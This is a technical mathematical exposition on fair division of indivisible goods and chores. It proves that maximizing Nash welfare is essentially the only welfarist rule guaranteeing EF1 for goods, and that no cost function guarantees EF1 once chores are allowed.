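The theorem covers every function *f* that never falls when a utility rises and that, where all utilities are positive, is continuous and rises when everyone's utility rises. Suppose that whenever everyone can have positive utility, at least one allocation that maximises *f* is PROP*k*. Then *f* is an increasing function of the product of the utilities when they are all positive, and its value is lower for any list of utilities that contains a zero than for every list that does not. The converse follows from the theorem of Caragiannis and colleagues, since EF1 implies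 PROP*k*.

The proof uses only identical goods, although the agents may place different values on them.

### From fairness to an inequality

For any list of positive utilities *x = (x₁, …, xₙ)*, we can create *nL* identical goods, where *L* is a large whole number. Agent *i* values each good at *xᵢ/L*, so an equal share of *L* goods is worth *xᵢ* to her.

PROP*k* requires each agent to get at least *L − k* goods, because *k* more goods must bring her up to *L*. Nobody can therefore get more than *L + (n − 1)k*. When *L* is much larger than *k*, both limits are within a small percentage of *L*, so each agent's utility must be close to *xᵢ*.

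For example, let *x* = (6, 2), *k* = 3 and *L* = 1,000. There are 2,000 goods, worth 0.006 each to Alice and 0.002 each to Bob. PROP3 requires each of them to get between 997 and 1,003 goods. Alice's utility is then between 5.982 and 6.018, and Bob's is between 1.994 and 2.006.

The rule must prefer one of these divisions to all the unfair ones. Giving Alice 1,500 goods and Bob 500 gives them utilities of 9 and 1, while giving Alice 500 and Bob 1,500 gives them 3 and 3. So *f* must score (6, 2) at least as high as (9, 1) and (3, 3), apart from an error that vanishes as *L* grows. This already rules out the sum, which is 8 for (6, 2) but 10 for (9, 1), and the minimum, which is 2 for (6, 2) but 3 for (3, 3). The product passes because it is 12 for (6, 2) and 9 for the other two.

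In general, if agent *i* gets *dᵢ* goods, her utility is *yᵢ = dᵢxᵢ/L*. The numbers of goods add up to *nL*, so the ratios *yᵢ/xᵢ* add up to *n*. Conversely, if *y* is any positive list whose ratios to *x* add up to *n*, we can get as close to it as we like by making *L* large and rounding the number of goods each agent gets. The fair allocation that the rule can choose scores at least as high as this alternative for every *L*. Since *f* is continuous, the same holds in the limit:

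*f(x) ≥ f(y)* whenever *y₁/x₁ + … + yₙ/xₙ = n*.

### The multiply-and-divide lemma

The inequality implies that the score stays the same if we multiply one utility by any positive number *T* and divide another by *T*.

Suppose we start from (6, 2) and want to reach (12, 1), so *T* = 2. The ratios 2 and 1/2 add up to 2.5 instead of 2, so the inequality does not apply directly. But we can move toward (12, 1) in many small steps. Let *s* be the natural logarithm of *T*, here about 0.693, and *S* the number of steps, with *S* larger than the absolute value of *s*. In each step, we multiply the first utility by *1 + s/S* and the second by *1 − s/S*. These two factors add up to 2, and any other agents' utilities stay the same, so all the ratios add up to *n*. The inequality therefore applies to each step, and the score cannot rise.

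The more steps we use, the closer we end up to (12, 1):

| Steps | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 11.73 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 11.97 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 11.997 | 0.9998 |

This works for any *T*, because *(1 + s/S)^S* approaches *eˢ = T* and *(1 − s/S)^S* approaches *e⁻ˢ = 1/T* as *S* grows. Each step reduces the product of the two utilities by the fraction *s²/S²*. All *S* steps together reduce it by about *s²/S*, which tends to zero.

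Since the score never rises along the way, continuity gives *f(6, 2) ≥ f(12, 1)*. Starting from (12, 1) with *T* = 1/2 gives *f(12, 1) ≥ f(6, 2)*, so the two scores are equal. The same argument works for any positive list and any two of its entries, which proves the lemma.

### Why only the product matters

Suppose two lists of positive utilities have the same product. We can turn one into the other by changing one entry at a time and adjusting the last entry to keep the product fixed. To get from (2, 3, 4) to (6, 4, 1), we first triple the 2 and divide the 4 by 3, which gives (6, 3, 4/3). We then multiply the 3 by 4/3 and divide the last entry by 4/3. Once the other entries match, the last one must match too, because the products are equal. By the lemma, none of these steps changes the score, so lists with the same product have the same score.

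A higher product also means a higher score, because a list with product *t* has the same score as the list in which everyone's utility is the *n*th root of *t*. Raising *t* raises everyone's utility in that equal list, and therefore the score.

We still need to consider lists that contain a zero, such as (1,000, 0). Replacing the zero with 0.0005 cannot lower the score, and the new list has a product of 1/2. The list (1, 1) has a product of 1, so it must score higher than both. The same argument works for any list with zeros and any positive list, because we can replace the zeros with positive numbers small enough to make the first list's product smaller than the second's. So whenever everyone can have positive utility, the rule chooses from exactly the same allocations as MNW.

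### What the assumptions rule out

Continuity excludes functions that jump. Suppose we score each list by its product, but add 1 to every score above 12 and give lists with a product of exactly 12 a score between 12 and 13 that rises with the first agent's utility. This function still selects allocations with the largest product, but it is no longer a function of the product alone because it breaks ties at 12 in the first agent's favour.

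The requirement that *f* rises excludes functions with flat stretches. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) shows that even a short flat stretch can make a rule that adds up a function of each utility fail EF1. Suppose the function is constant between 10 and 11, and two agents share 84 goods worth 1/4 each to both. An equal split gives each agent 10.5. Giving one agent 43 goods and the other 41 gives utilities of 10.75 and 10.25. Both allocations have the same score, so the rule may choose the second, which is not EF1.

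The theorem also leaves out instances in which every allocation gives some agent zero utility, where maximizing the product alone does not guarantee EF1 either. However, the two-stage version of MNW corresponds to a single welfare function, *m + P/(1 + P)*, where *m* is the number of agents with positive utility and *P* is the product of those agents' utilities. If no agent has positive utility, the function equals zero. The fraction is always less than 1, so one more agent with positive utility outweighs any change in *P*.

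### Harmonic welfare

Other welfare functions can guarantee EF1 if we restrict the values that agents may report. If all values are whole numbers, one alternative is *maximum harmonic welfare* (MHW). An agent with utility *u* contributes

*1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u*

to the score, or 0 if *u* = 0, and the rule maximises the total. Such allocations are Pareto efficient because any Pareto improvement would raise the total. Montanari, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness for Submodular Valuations*, proved that they are also EF1.

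The proof resembles the one for the product. Suppose that Alice would still envy Bob whichever good we removed from his bundle. Among his goods that Alice values, choose the one with the smallest ratio of Bob's value to Alice's value. If the good is worth nothing to Bob, moving it to Alice raises the score. Otherwise, let the good be worth *p* to Alice and *q* to Bob, let Bob's whole bundle be worth *V* to Alice and *w* to Bob, and let *u* be Alice's current utility. As in the earlier proof, *q/w ≤ p/V*.

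Because all values are whole numbers, Alice's envy exceeds the EF1 limit by at least 1, so *u + p ≤ V − 1*. Moving the good to her raises her part of the score by *1/(u + 1) + … + 1/(u + p)*. This is at least *1/(V − p) + … + 1/(V − 1)*, which is more than *ln(V/(V − p))*. Bob's part falls by *1/(w − q + 1) + … + 1/w*, which is less than *ln(w/(w − q))*. Since *q/w ≤ p/V*, Bob's logarithm is no larger than Alice's. The transfer therefore raises the total score, so the original allocation did not maximise it.

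MHW doesn't need a second stage when somebody must receive nothing. If three people value two paintings at 1 each, giving both to one person scores 1.5, while giving one each to two people scores 2.

It can also choose very differently from MNW when everyone could get something. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen give an example that looks like this with four agents:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
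| Alice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The only way to give everyone positive utility is to give *a* to Alice, *b* to Bob, *c* to Carol and *d* to Dan. MNW does this, for utilities of 4, 1, 1 and 1. MHW gives *b* to Carol and both *c* and *d* to Dan, for utilities of 4, 0, 3 and 4. This allocation is also EF1 and Pareto efficient, and its total utility is 11 instead of 7. But Bob gets nothing, so which allocation is better depends on how much his loss of 1 matters compared with Carol's gain of 2 and Dan's gain of 3.

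MHW also depends on the units in which agents express their values. If Bob multiplied all his values by 1,000, MHW would give him good a and leave Alice with nothing. MNW would choose the same allocation as before.

The guarantee can fail if values are not whole numbers. The harmonic sum has a standard extension to fractions, which Montanari and colleagues tested with three goods. Alice values them at 0, 4 and 4, and Bob values them at 1.9, 2 and 2. This is Suksompong's instance with *y* = 4, *z* = 2 and *ε* = 0.1. Giving Alice both of the goods she wants scores about 4.18, more than the even split, which scores about 4.14. Bob is left with a good he values at 1.9, but he values Alice's bundle at 2 even after one of its goods is removed. His envy exceeds the limit by only 0.1, and the proof for whole numbers relies on an excess of at least 1.

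### When is the product the only option?

Celine, Suksompong and Yuen examined which restrictions on the values let in other rules. They considered rules that add up a function *f* of each agent's utility, and instances where everyone can have positive utility:

| Instances | Functions *f* that guarantee EF1 |
|---|---|
| Each agent values all goods equally | Only logarithms |
| Only two different values occur | Only logarithms |
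| All agents have the same total value, three or more agents | Only logarithms |
| All agents have the same total value, two agents | Others too; full list unknown |
| All values are 0 or 1 | Any *f* that adds less for each extra good |
| All values are whole numbers | Others too; full list unknown |

With three or more agents, equal totals are not enough to stop agents from dividing goods on very different scales. We can take Suksompong's instance and add one very valuable good and an agent who wants nothing else. The original agents value this good at whatever amount makes all the totals equal. The rule gives it to the new agent, so the original agents divide the other goods on scales as different as before.

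This construction requires more than two agents. Eckart and colleagues showed that with only two, several other functions guarantee EF1, including *f(u) = −1/u*.

If all values are whole numbers, another option is to maximise the product of *u + c*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. Larger constants fail. Suppose two identical goods are worth 1 each to Alice and 3 each to Bob. With *c* = 2, giving them one good each scores 3 × 5 = 15, but giving Bob both scores 2 × 8 = 16.

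All the functions that work for whole numbers resemble the logarithm. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen proved that the increase from *f(x)* to *f(x + 1)* must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*x*. With square roots, the increases shrink too slowly. If two identical goods are worth 1 each to Alice and 6 each to Bob, splitting them scores 1 + √6 (about 3.45), while giving Bob both scores √12 (about 3.46), so Alice gets nothing. With *−1/u*, the increases shrink too fast, so it also fails for whole numbers in general.

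The choice of welfare function is widest when every agent values each good at 0 or 1. Suppose *f* adds less for each extra good. If one agent would still envy another after we removed any one good from the other's bundle, then giving her a good she wants from that bundle raises the score. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, note that all these functions lead to the same rule as MNW. So does *leximin*, which maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. With such values, EF1 therefore gives no reason to prefer the product to these alternatives.

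Even with such simple values, EF1 and Pareto efficiency do not settle the allocation. Suppose that Alice wants the first four of eight goods and Bob wants the last six. MNW gives them four each. Giving Alice only the two goods that Bob does not want is also envy-free and Pareto efficient. Brandl and colleagues therefore looked for further conditions that would single out MNW among all rules, welfarist or not. They proved that EF1 does so together with four others:

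- Nobody can gain by misreporting what she wants.
- Relabelling the goods does not change anyone's utility.
- The rule hands out exactly the goods that somebody wants.
- If an agent stops wanting a good that she did not receive, the allocation stays the same.

These conditions do not single out MNW for additive values in general, because an agent with such values can sometimes gain under MNW by misreporting them.

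### Why uniqueness matters for chores

Goods are a special case of mixed manna, so any welfare function that guarantees EF1 for mixed manna must also guarantee it for goods. If the function meets the assumptions of the theorem, it must rank lists of positive utilities by their product. Its ranking can differ from that of Nash welfare only when a list contains zero or negative utilities. Weakening EF1 to EF*k* or PROP*k* does not allow any other ranking of positive utilities. If all the items are chores, nobody has positive utility, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a version of the multiply-and-divide lemma also works for costs.

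## What happens when the product is applied to chores or mixed items?

A product of negative numbers is a poor measure of welfare. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* (2023) says that Nash welfare loses its meaning when utilities can be negative, and treats leximin as the natural substitute. But leximin depends on the scale of each agent's values. If ten identical chores are worth −1 each to Alice and −1 billion each to Bob, leximin gives all ten to Alice, which is far from EF1.

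To keep the product, we can multiply the utilities with their minus signs included, or drop the signs and either minimise or maximise the product of the costs. *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) shows with small examples that each of these can violate EF1.

### Keeping the minus signs

In their first example, Alice likes a and hates b, Bob likes b and hates a, and both like c:

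| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Bob | −4 | 2 | 1 |

There are eight possible allocations:

| Alice's items | Bob's items | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a, c | −4, −3 | 12 |
| b, c | a | −3, −4 | 12 |
| a | b, c | 2, 3 | 6 |
| a, c | b | 3, 2 | 6 |
| none | a, b, c | 0, −1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | none | −1, 0 | 0 |
| c | a, b | 1, −2 | −2 |
| a, b | c | −2, 1 | −2 |

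The largest product is 12, and both allocations that reach it give each agent the item they hate. Swapping a and b would make both agents better off, so neither allocation is Pareto efficient. Neither is EF1 either. If Alice has b and c, she values her own bundle at −3 and Bob's at 2. Removing b raises her bundle's value only to 1, and removing a lowers Bob's only to 0, so she envies him in both cases.

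The signed product is not a welfare function in the sense defined earlier, because it can fall when everyone's utility rises. Going from (−3, −4) to (−1, −1) helps both agents but lowers the product from 12 to 1. If all the items are chores, the rule maximises the product of the agents' disutilities when the number of agents is even, because the minus signs cancel, and minimises it when the number is odd, because one minus sign remains.

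The example is easy to fix because each item is liked by at least one agent. When some agents like an item and others dislike it, Barman and Verma (2025), in *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, replace the negative values with zero. Any Pareto-efficient allocation for the new values gives the item to someone who likes it, so agents value their own bundles the same as before. The change can only raise their values for other agents' bundles, so if such an allocation is EF1 for the new values, it is also EF1 for the original ones. In the example, all three items become goods, and the theorem for goods applies.

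If nobody likes an item but somebody values it at zero, giving it to that person harms no one. The difficult items are therefore those that everybody dislikes.

### Minimising the product of costs

An agent's *cost* is her utility with the sign reversed, so a bundle she values at −3 costs her 3. Since people want low costs, minimising the product of costs may seem the obvious counterpart to maximising the product of utilities for goods. Aleksandrov and Walsh considered it natural because agents would tend to get the chores they mind least.

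Liu and colleagues point out that having no goods is the worst possible outcome, while having no chores is the best. An agent with no goods makes the product of utilities zero, so the rule for goods avoids this where it can. An agent with no chores also makes the product of costs zero, but this is the best possible score when the product is being minimised. The rule for chores can therefore give one person all the chores. With three or more agents, it can also be inefficient, because if one agent is idle, the product stays at zero even if two others have each other's favourite chores.

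Requiring everyone to do at least one chore does not help much. Suppose two agents share four identical chores that cost 1 each:

| Split | Product of costs |
|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 |

The rule now gives three chores to one agent and one to the other. This allocation is not EF1, because the first agent would still have more chores than the second if we disregarded one of the three. The gap grows with the number of chores. With 100 of them, the rule gives one agent 99, because 99 × 1 is much less than 50 × 50.

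This happens because the product responds to percentage changes. For goods, that favours people who have little, but for chores it works against people who already have many. Giving a second chore to someone with one doubles the product of costs, while giving a fourth to someone with three raises it by only a third. A rule that minimises the product therefore tends to give the next chore to the person who already has more.

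### Maximising the product of costs

Maximising the product of costs instead divides identical chores evenly. Aleksandrov and Walsh note that if the number of identical chores is a multiple of the number of agents, the EF1 allocations are exactly those with the largest product of costs.

The rule also works for chores of different sizes, as long as all agents agree on the disutility of each one. The total disutility is then the same in every allocation, so every allocation is Pareto efficient. Suppose Alice's chores have total disutility *y* and Bob's have *x*, and she would still envy him without one of her chores, which has disutility *g*. Then *y − g > x*, so moving that chore to Bob increases the product from *xy* to *(x + g)(y − g)*, a gain of *g(y − g − x)*. An allocation that violates EF1 therefore cannot have the largest product.

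When people disagree about the costs, however, the rule has a reason to give them the chores they dislike most, since this raises the product. Aleksandrov and Walsh give this example:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Bob | −1 | −2 | −4 |

If Alice does a while Bob does b and c, their costs are 2 and 6, and the product is 12. Swapping a and b would reduce the costs to 1 and 5, which is better for both, but the product would fall to 5. The original allocation is also not EF1, because Bob's bundle costs him 2 even without c, and Alice's would cost him only 1.

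The example leaves one way out. The product is also 12 if one agent does c and the other does a and b. This allocation is EF1 and Pareto efficient, so a favourable tie-break would rescue the rule. A small change removes this possibility. If c costs both agents 3 instead of 4, the products are as follows, leaving out the two allocations in which one agent does everything:

| Alice's chores | Bob's chores | Costs | Product |
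|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2, 5 | 10 |
| a, c | b | 5, 2 | 10 |
| c | a, b | 3, 3 | 9 |
| a, b | c | 3, 3 | 9 |
| b | a, c | 1, 4 | 4 |
| b, c | a | 4, 1 | 4 |

Now both allocations with the largest product violate EF1 and Pareto efficiency. The other four allocations in the table satisfy both.

For goods, maximising the product of utilities favours allocations in which utilities are both high and equal. For chores, minimising the product of disutilities favours low disutilities but also inequality, while maximising it favours equality but also high disutilities.

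### Maximising costs among efficient allocations

We could try to prevent this waste by choosing the Pareto-efficient allocation with the largest product of costs. In the modified example, this gives an EF1 allocation with costs of 3 and 3. A version of this rule gives fair allocations when chores can be split.

For indivisible chores, it can fail even if each chore has only two possible costs. Ebadian, Peters and Shah, in *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores*, give an instance with these costs:

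| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carol | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone finds a and b difficult. Alice finds the other six chores easy, while Bob, Carol and Dan each find only two of them easy. The largest product of costs among efficient allocations is 128. One allocation with this product gives Alice e, f, g and h, Bob c and d, Carol a, and Dan b, for costs of 4, 2, 4 and 4. This allocation is not EF1, because Alice's bundle would still cost her 3 after removing one chore, while Bob's would cost her only 2.

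Breaking ties differently does not help. The only other allocations that reach 128 swap the roles of Bob, Carol and Dan or exchange the two difficult chores. In every case, Alice has four easy chores and someone else has just two that she would also find easy.

A fair and efficient allocation does exist. Suppose Alice does a and c, Bob does b and d, Carol does e and f, and Dan does g and h. Each chore goes to someone with the lowest cost for it, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. The allocation is also EF1, because removing the difficult chore from Alice's or Bob's share leaves only one easy chore, and Carol and Dan envy nobody. But the costs are 5, 5, 2 and 2, so the product is only 100.

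### Where the proof for goods breaks down

The proof for goods does not cover negative utilities, but it can also break down when everyone has positive utility, if some people hold chores as well as goods. Consider these values:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Suppose Alice has item a and Bob has the rest, so their utilities are 2 and 3. Alice values Bob's bundle at 5, and still at 3 without one of its goods, so the allocation is not EF1. If every item were a good, then by the proof, transferring some single good from Bob to Alice would raise the product.

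The line that fails is the inequality in step 2,

*uⱼ(Aⱼ)/uᵢ(Aⱼ) ≥ r*,

where *r* is the smallest such ratio for any single good that *i* wants from the bundle. For this to follow, *j*'s values for the goods that *i* wants must add up to no more than *j*'s value for the whole bundle. That is always true if the rest of the bundle is worth zero or more to *j*, but it can fail if *j* also has a chore. In the example, the ratio for each of b, c and d is 2/2 = 1. Bob values these three goods at 6, but the chore reduces the value of his bundle to 3. The ratio for the whole bundle is therefore only 3/5.

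As a result, the proof underestimates how much a good matters to Bob. Losing b would cost him a third of what his goods are worth, but two thirds of his utility. The best transfer includes the chore:

| Moved to Alice | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| e | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| b and e | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Moving b and e together doubles the product and gives an EF1 allocation. The example therefore shows that the proof fails, but it does not show that maximizing the product can violate EF1.

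### Requiring positive utility for everyone

A natural repair is to maximise the product over only the allocations that give everyone positive utility, if there are any. In the first example of Aleksandrov and Walsh, this excludes both allocations with a product of 12. The largest remaining product is 6, which we get by giving a to Alice, b to Bob, and c to either of them. Both allocations are envy-free and Pareto efficient, so the example is not a counterexample to the repaired rule.

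The rule is always Pareto efficient. If everyone has positive utility in an allocation, any Pareto improvement on it also gives everyone positive utility, so the improvement is allowed under the rule and has a larger product. In *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) showed that when items can be split, this restricted product is maximised by the competitive rule, a market rule that gives everyone an equal budget.

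The restricted rule also guarantees EF1 for indivisible items. This result is not in the works cited here, but it follows from a short argument in which a group of items that may include chores is moved, as in the example above.

Suppose an allocation gives everyone positive utility, but *i* would still envy *j* no matter which single item we removed. We can rescale their values so that *uᵢ(Aᵢ) = uⱼ(Aⱼ) = 1*, which changes neither who envies whom nor which allocation has the larger product. Let *X* be *i*'s value for *j*'s bundle. Because *i* would still envy *j* after any removal, *X* is greater than 1, and *i* values every item in *j*'s bundle at less than *X* − 1.

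1. **Rank the items.** For each item *h* in *j*'s bundle, calculate *uⱼ(h) − uᵢ(h)/X*, and put the items in order from the lowest result to the highest. Over the whole bundle, the results add up to 1 − *X/X* = 0. If we add them up from the lowest, the running total can therefore never be above zero. So if *S* consists of the first few items in the ranking, *uⱼ(S) ≤ uᵢ(S)/X*.

2. **Choose the group.** Add items to *S* in this order and stop as soon as *i* values the group positively. This must happen at some point, because she values the whole bundle at *X*. Call her value for the group *s*. Before we added the last item, the group was worth zero or less to her, so *s* is no more than her value for that item. It is therefore less than *X* − 1.

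3. **Move the group to *i*.** Her utility becomes 1 + *s*, and *j*'s is at least 1 − *s/X*, which is still positive. The product of their utilities was 1, and is now at least

   *(1 + s)(1 − s/X) = 1 + s(X − 1 − s)/X*.

   This is greater than 1 because *s* is positive and less than *X* − 1.

Nobody else's utility changes, so the original allocation did not have the largest product. In the example with five items, the chore e comes first in the ranking and one of Bob's goods comes next. Alice values e negatively but the two items together positively, so the pair moved in the argument is the same pair that doubled the product.

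The rule applies only when everyone can have positive utility, and it can be hard to tell whether they can. The matching method used for goods is not enough when there are chores. Suppose two agents assign the same whole-number values to some goods, with a total of 2*T*, and both value each of two chores at −(*T* − ½). Both agents can have positive utility only if each takes one chore and goods worth exactly *T*. Checking whether this is possible means deciding whether the goods can be split into two sets of equal value, which is NP-hard.

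If all the items are chores, nobody can have positive utility, so the repaired rule has nothing to choose from. We also cannot extend it by copying the two-stage rule for goods, which starts by giving positive utility to as many agents as possible. Suppose two agents must divide a good worth 1 to each and a chore worth −5 to each. To give anyone positive utility, we have to give the good to one agent and the chore to the other. The second agent would still envy the first if we removed either item, so this allocation is not EF1. Giving both items to one agent is Pareto efficient, and it is EF1 because her envy disappears when we remove the chore, but it leaves nobody with positive utility.

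## Why can no welfare function guarantee EF1 once chores are allowed?

Eckart and colleagues proved that no rule that minimises a fixed function of the agents' costs can guarantee EF1 for chores, even with only two agents. The failures in the previous section are therefore not specific to the product. Round-robin does achieve EF1 for chores, but it does not minimise such a function. The proof does not rely on efficiency.

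### The theorem

A *cost function* *C* turns the list of the agents' costs into one number, and the rule picks an allocation that minimises that number. The only requirement is that *C* rises whenever every agent's cost rises. *C* may be discontinuous and may give more weight to one agent than to another. Minimising *C* is the same as maximising the welfare function −*C*.

The main theorem is about chores that can be split. An allocation is *β-approximately envy-free* if no agent thinks her share costs more than *β* times anyone else's, so *β* = 1 is ordinary envy-freeness. Eckart and colleagues showed that no cost function guarantees *β*-approximate envy-freeness, however large *β* is. Yet an envy-free allocation always exists, because we can give everyone an equal part of every chore.

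For indivisible chores, the corresponding standard lets an agent ignore up to *k* of her own chores before comparing. The theorem also rules out this guarantee for every *β* and *k*, including EF1, where both equal 1.

### An illustration with four chores

The following example illustrates the method of the proof. It uses the costs from Eckart and colleagues' construction for *β* = 1, but with indivisible chores:

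| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

There are 16 allocations, but they produce only eight different lists of costs:

| Alice's chores | Alice's cost | Bob's cost | EF1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 4 | 0 | No |
| b, c and d | 3 | 1 | No |
| a and two others | 3 | 4 | No |
| two of b, c and d | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| a and one other | 2 | 8 | Yes |
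| one of b, c and d | 1 | 9 | No |
| only a | 1 | 12 | No |
| none | 0 | 13 | No |

EF1 requires each agent to do exactly two chores. If Alice does three, her disutility is still 2 after she disregards one, while Bob's bundle would give her a disutility of only 1. If Bob does a and two others, his disutility is still 5 after he disregards one, while Alice's bundle would give him a disutility of 4. The other uneven splits violate EF1 by a larger margin.

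Suppose now that a cost function *C* guarantees EF1.

1. In this instance, an allocation with costs (2, 5) or (2, 8) must minimise *C*. One of these lists therefore scores no higher than (3, 1), which is also available.

2. Both lists are worse for both agents than (1, 3), so *C* must give them a higher score than (1, 3). Together with step 1, this means that *C(3, 1) > C(1, 3)*. No allocation in this instance has costs of (1, 3), but *C* is the same function in every instance, so it still has to rank that list.

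3. Now let Alice and Bob exchange their costs for the chores, so that a costs Alice 1 and the others cost her 4 each. The same argument with the names reversed gives *C(1, 3) > C(3, 1)*.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no such function exists. Breaking ties in favour of EF1 allocations does not avoid the contradiction, because the argument assumes only that some EF1 allocation is among those with the lowest score.

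If *C* treats the agents alike, (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same score, and step 2 is already a contradiction. Step 3 is needed for functions that favour one agent. For example, suppose *C* is the square of Bob's cost plus ten times the square of Alice's. In the original instance, the lowest score is 65, for costs of (2, 5), so favouring Alice corrects the unfairness to her and the rule picks an EF1 allocation. After the exchange, the lowest score is 16, for costs of (0, 4), and the rule is unfair to Bob, who does every chore.

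### From exact to approximate fairness

To cover larger values of *β*, Eckart and colleagues add more of the chores Bob strongly dislikes and increase his disutility for them. We need to consider only whole numbers, because a guarantee for one *β* also holds for every larger one. Let there be *m* = 2*β* + 2 chores. Alice has disutility 1 for each, while Bob has disutility 1 for one of them and *m* for each of the others.

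Alice's share may cost her at most *β* times what Bob's share would cost her. Since all the chores together would cost her *m*, Bob's share would cost her at least *m*/(*β* + 1) = 2. Bob therefore does at least two chores' worth of work, which costs him at least *m* + 1 even if it includes all of his cheap chore.

Bob's own limit works in the same way. All the chores together cost him *m*(*m* − 1) + 1, and Alice's share must account for at least a fraction 1/(*β* + 1) of this. No chore costs him more than *m*, so Alice has to do at least

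*2 − 2/m + 2/m²*

chores' worth of work, which is always more than 1.5.

Every allocation that meets the standard therefore costs Alice more than 1.5 and Bob at least *m* + 1, so it is worse for both than (1, *m* − 1). But if Bob does only his low-cost chore and Alice does the rest, the costs are (*m* − 1, 1). As before, it follows that *C(m − 1, 1) > C(1, m − 1)*, and swapping the agents' costs gives the opposite inequality, a contradiction. For example, when *β* = 10 there are 22 chores, and the two inequalities compare (21, 1) with (1, 21).

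Eckart and colleagues extend this to indivisible chores by cutting divisible ones into pieces so small that disregarding *k* of them makes almost no difference. If a divisible allocation violates the *β* limit by some margin, handing out small enough pieces in the same proportions also violates the version up to *k* chores. A function that fails for divisible chores therefore also fails for indivisible ones.

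We can also apply the two-instance argument directly to indivisible chores by cutting each original chore into *k* + 1 equal, indivisible pieces. With *β* = 2 and *k* = 3, for example, an agent may disregard three chores and still do twice as much as the other, and the construction has 24 chores. In convenient units, Alice's disutility is 1 for every chore, while Bob's is 1 for four of them and 6 for each of the other 20.

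- Alice can do at most 17 chores. If she did 18, she would have 15 left after disregarding three, which is more than twice Bob's six. Bob therefore does at least seven, at a cost of at least 4 + 3 × 6 = 22.
- Bob's chores can cost him at most 88, out of a total of 124. Alice's chores would therefore cost him at least 36, so she has at least six of them.

Every fair allocation therefore has costs of at least (6, 22), which is worse for both agents than (4, 20). If Bob does only his four low-cost chores, the costs are (20, 4), so *C(20, 4) > C(4, 20)*. Swapping the agents' costs again reverses the inequality.

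The theorem also rules out approximate versions of proportionality. For two agents, *β*-approximate proportionality requires that neither does more than *β*/2 of the work, measured by her own costs. At *β* = 2 this is no restriction, since it allows one agent to do everything. For any smaller *β*, it implies that an agent's share costs her at most *β*/(2 − *β*) times as much as the other's share would. A guarantee that neither agent does more than 95% of the work, for example, would imply 19-approximate envy-freeness, which the theorem excludes. A welfarist rule for chores therefore cannot guarantee *β*-approximate proportionality to two agents for any *β* below 2. The same holds for indivisible chores when agents may disregard up to *k* of them.

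### Adding a good does not help

Mixed manna includes instances in which every item is a chore, so a welfare function that guaranteed EF1 for mixed manna would also have to guarantee it for chores. The impossibility therefore carries over immediately. It does not depend on these extreme cases, though. We can add a small good to the four-chore example and repeat the argument:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
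|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Bob | −1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0.1 |

EF1 still requires each agent to do two chores. Whenever the chores alone violated EF1, envy of at least 1 remained after removing a chore, and a good worth 0.1 is too small to offset it. Removing the good instead of a chore would reduce the envy by only 0.1.

In every EF1 allocation, Alice's utility is therefore at most −1.9 and Bob's at most −4.9. Both would prefer utilities of (−0.9, −3). Now suppose that Alice does b, c and d, while Bob does a and receives e. The utilities are (−3, −0.9). A welfare function *W* that guarantees EF1 must score some EF1 allocation at least as high as this one, so

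*W(−3, −0.9) < W(−0.9, −3)*.

If the agents exchange their values for the items, we get the reverse inequality, as before.

This is consistent with the positive result in the previous section, which applies only if everyone can have positive utility at once. Here, whoever does a chore has negative utility, even with the good. A welfare function can rank lists of positive utilities by their product and select an EF1 allocation whenever everyone can have positive utility, but it must then fail to do so in some instances where they cannot.

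### The same conflict with identical chores

The four-chore example shows that no cost function works, but it doesn't explain why goods are different. The difference is easier to see with identical items, because EF1 then determines how many each agent gets. With two agents and four identical chores, each agent must do two.

Suppose first that there are four chores, each with a disutility of 2 for both agents. Splitting them two and two gives the agents disutilities of (4, 4), while splitting them three and one gives (6, 2). If *C* guarantees EF1, then *C(4, 4) ≤ C(6, 2)*.

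Now suppose that each chore costs Alice 3 and Bob 1. Doing two each costs them (6, 2), so the list that was unfair before is now the fair one. If Alice did one chore and Bob three, the costs would be (3, 3). This gives *C(6, 2) ≤ C(3, 3)*, and therefore

*C(4, 4) ≤ C(6, 2) ≤ C(3, 3)*.

But both agents have higher costs at (4, 4) than at (3, 3), so *C(4, 4)* must be larger than *C(3, 3)*.

With four identical goods, the same numbers cause no trouble. If a welfare function *f* guarantees EF1, the equal splits must score at least as high as the alternatives, so

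*f(4, 4) ≥ f(6, 2) ≥ f(3, 3)*.

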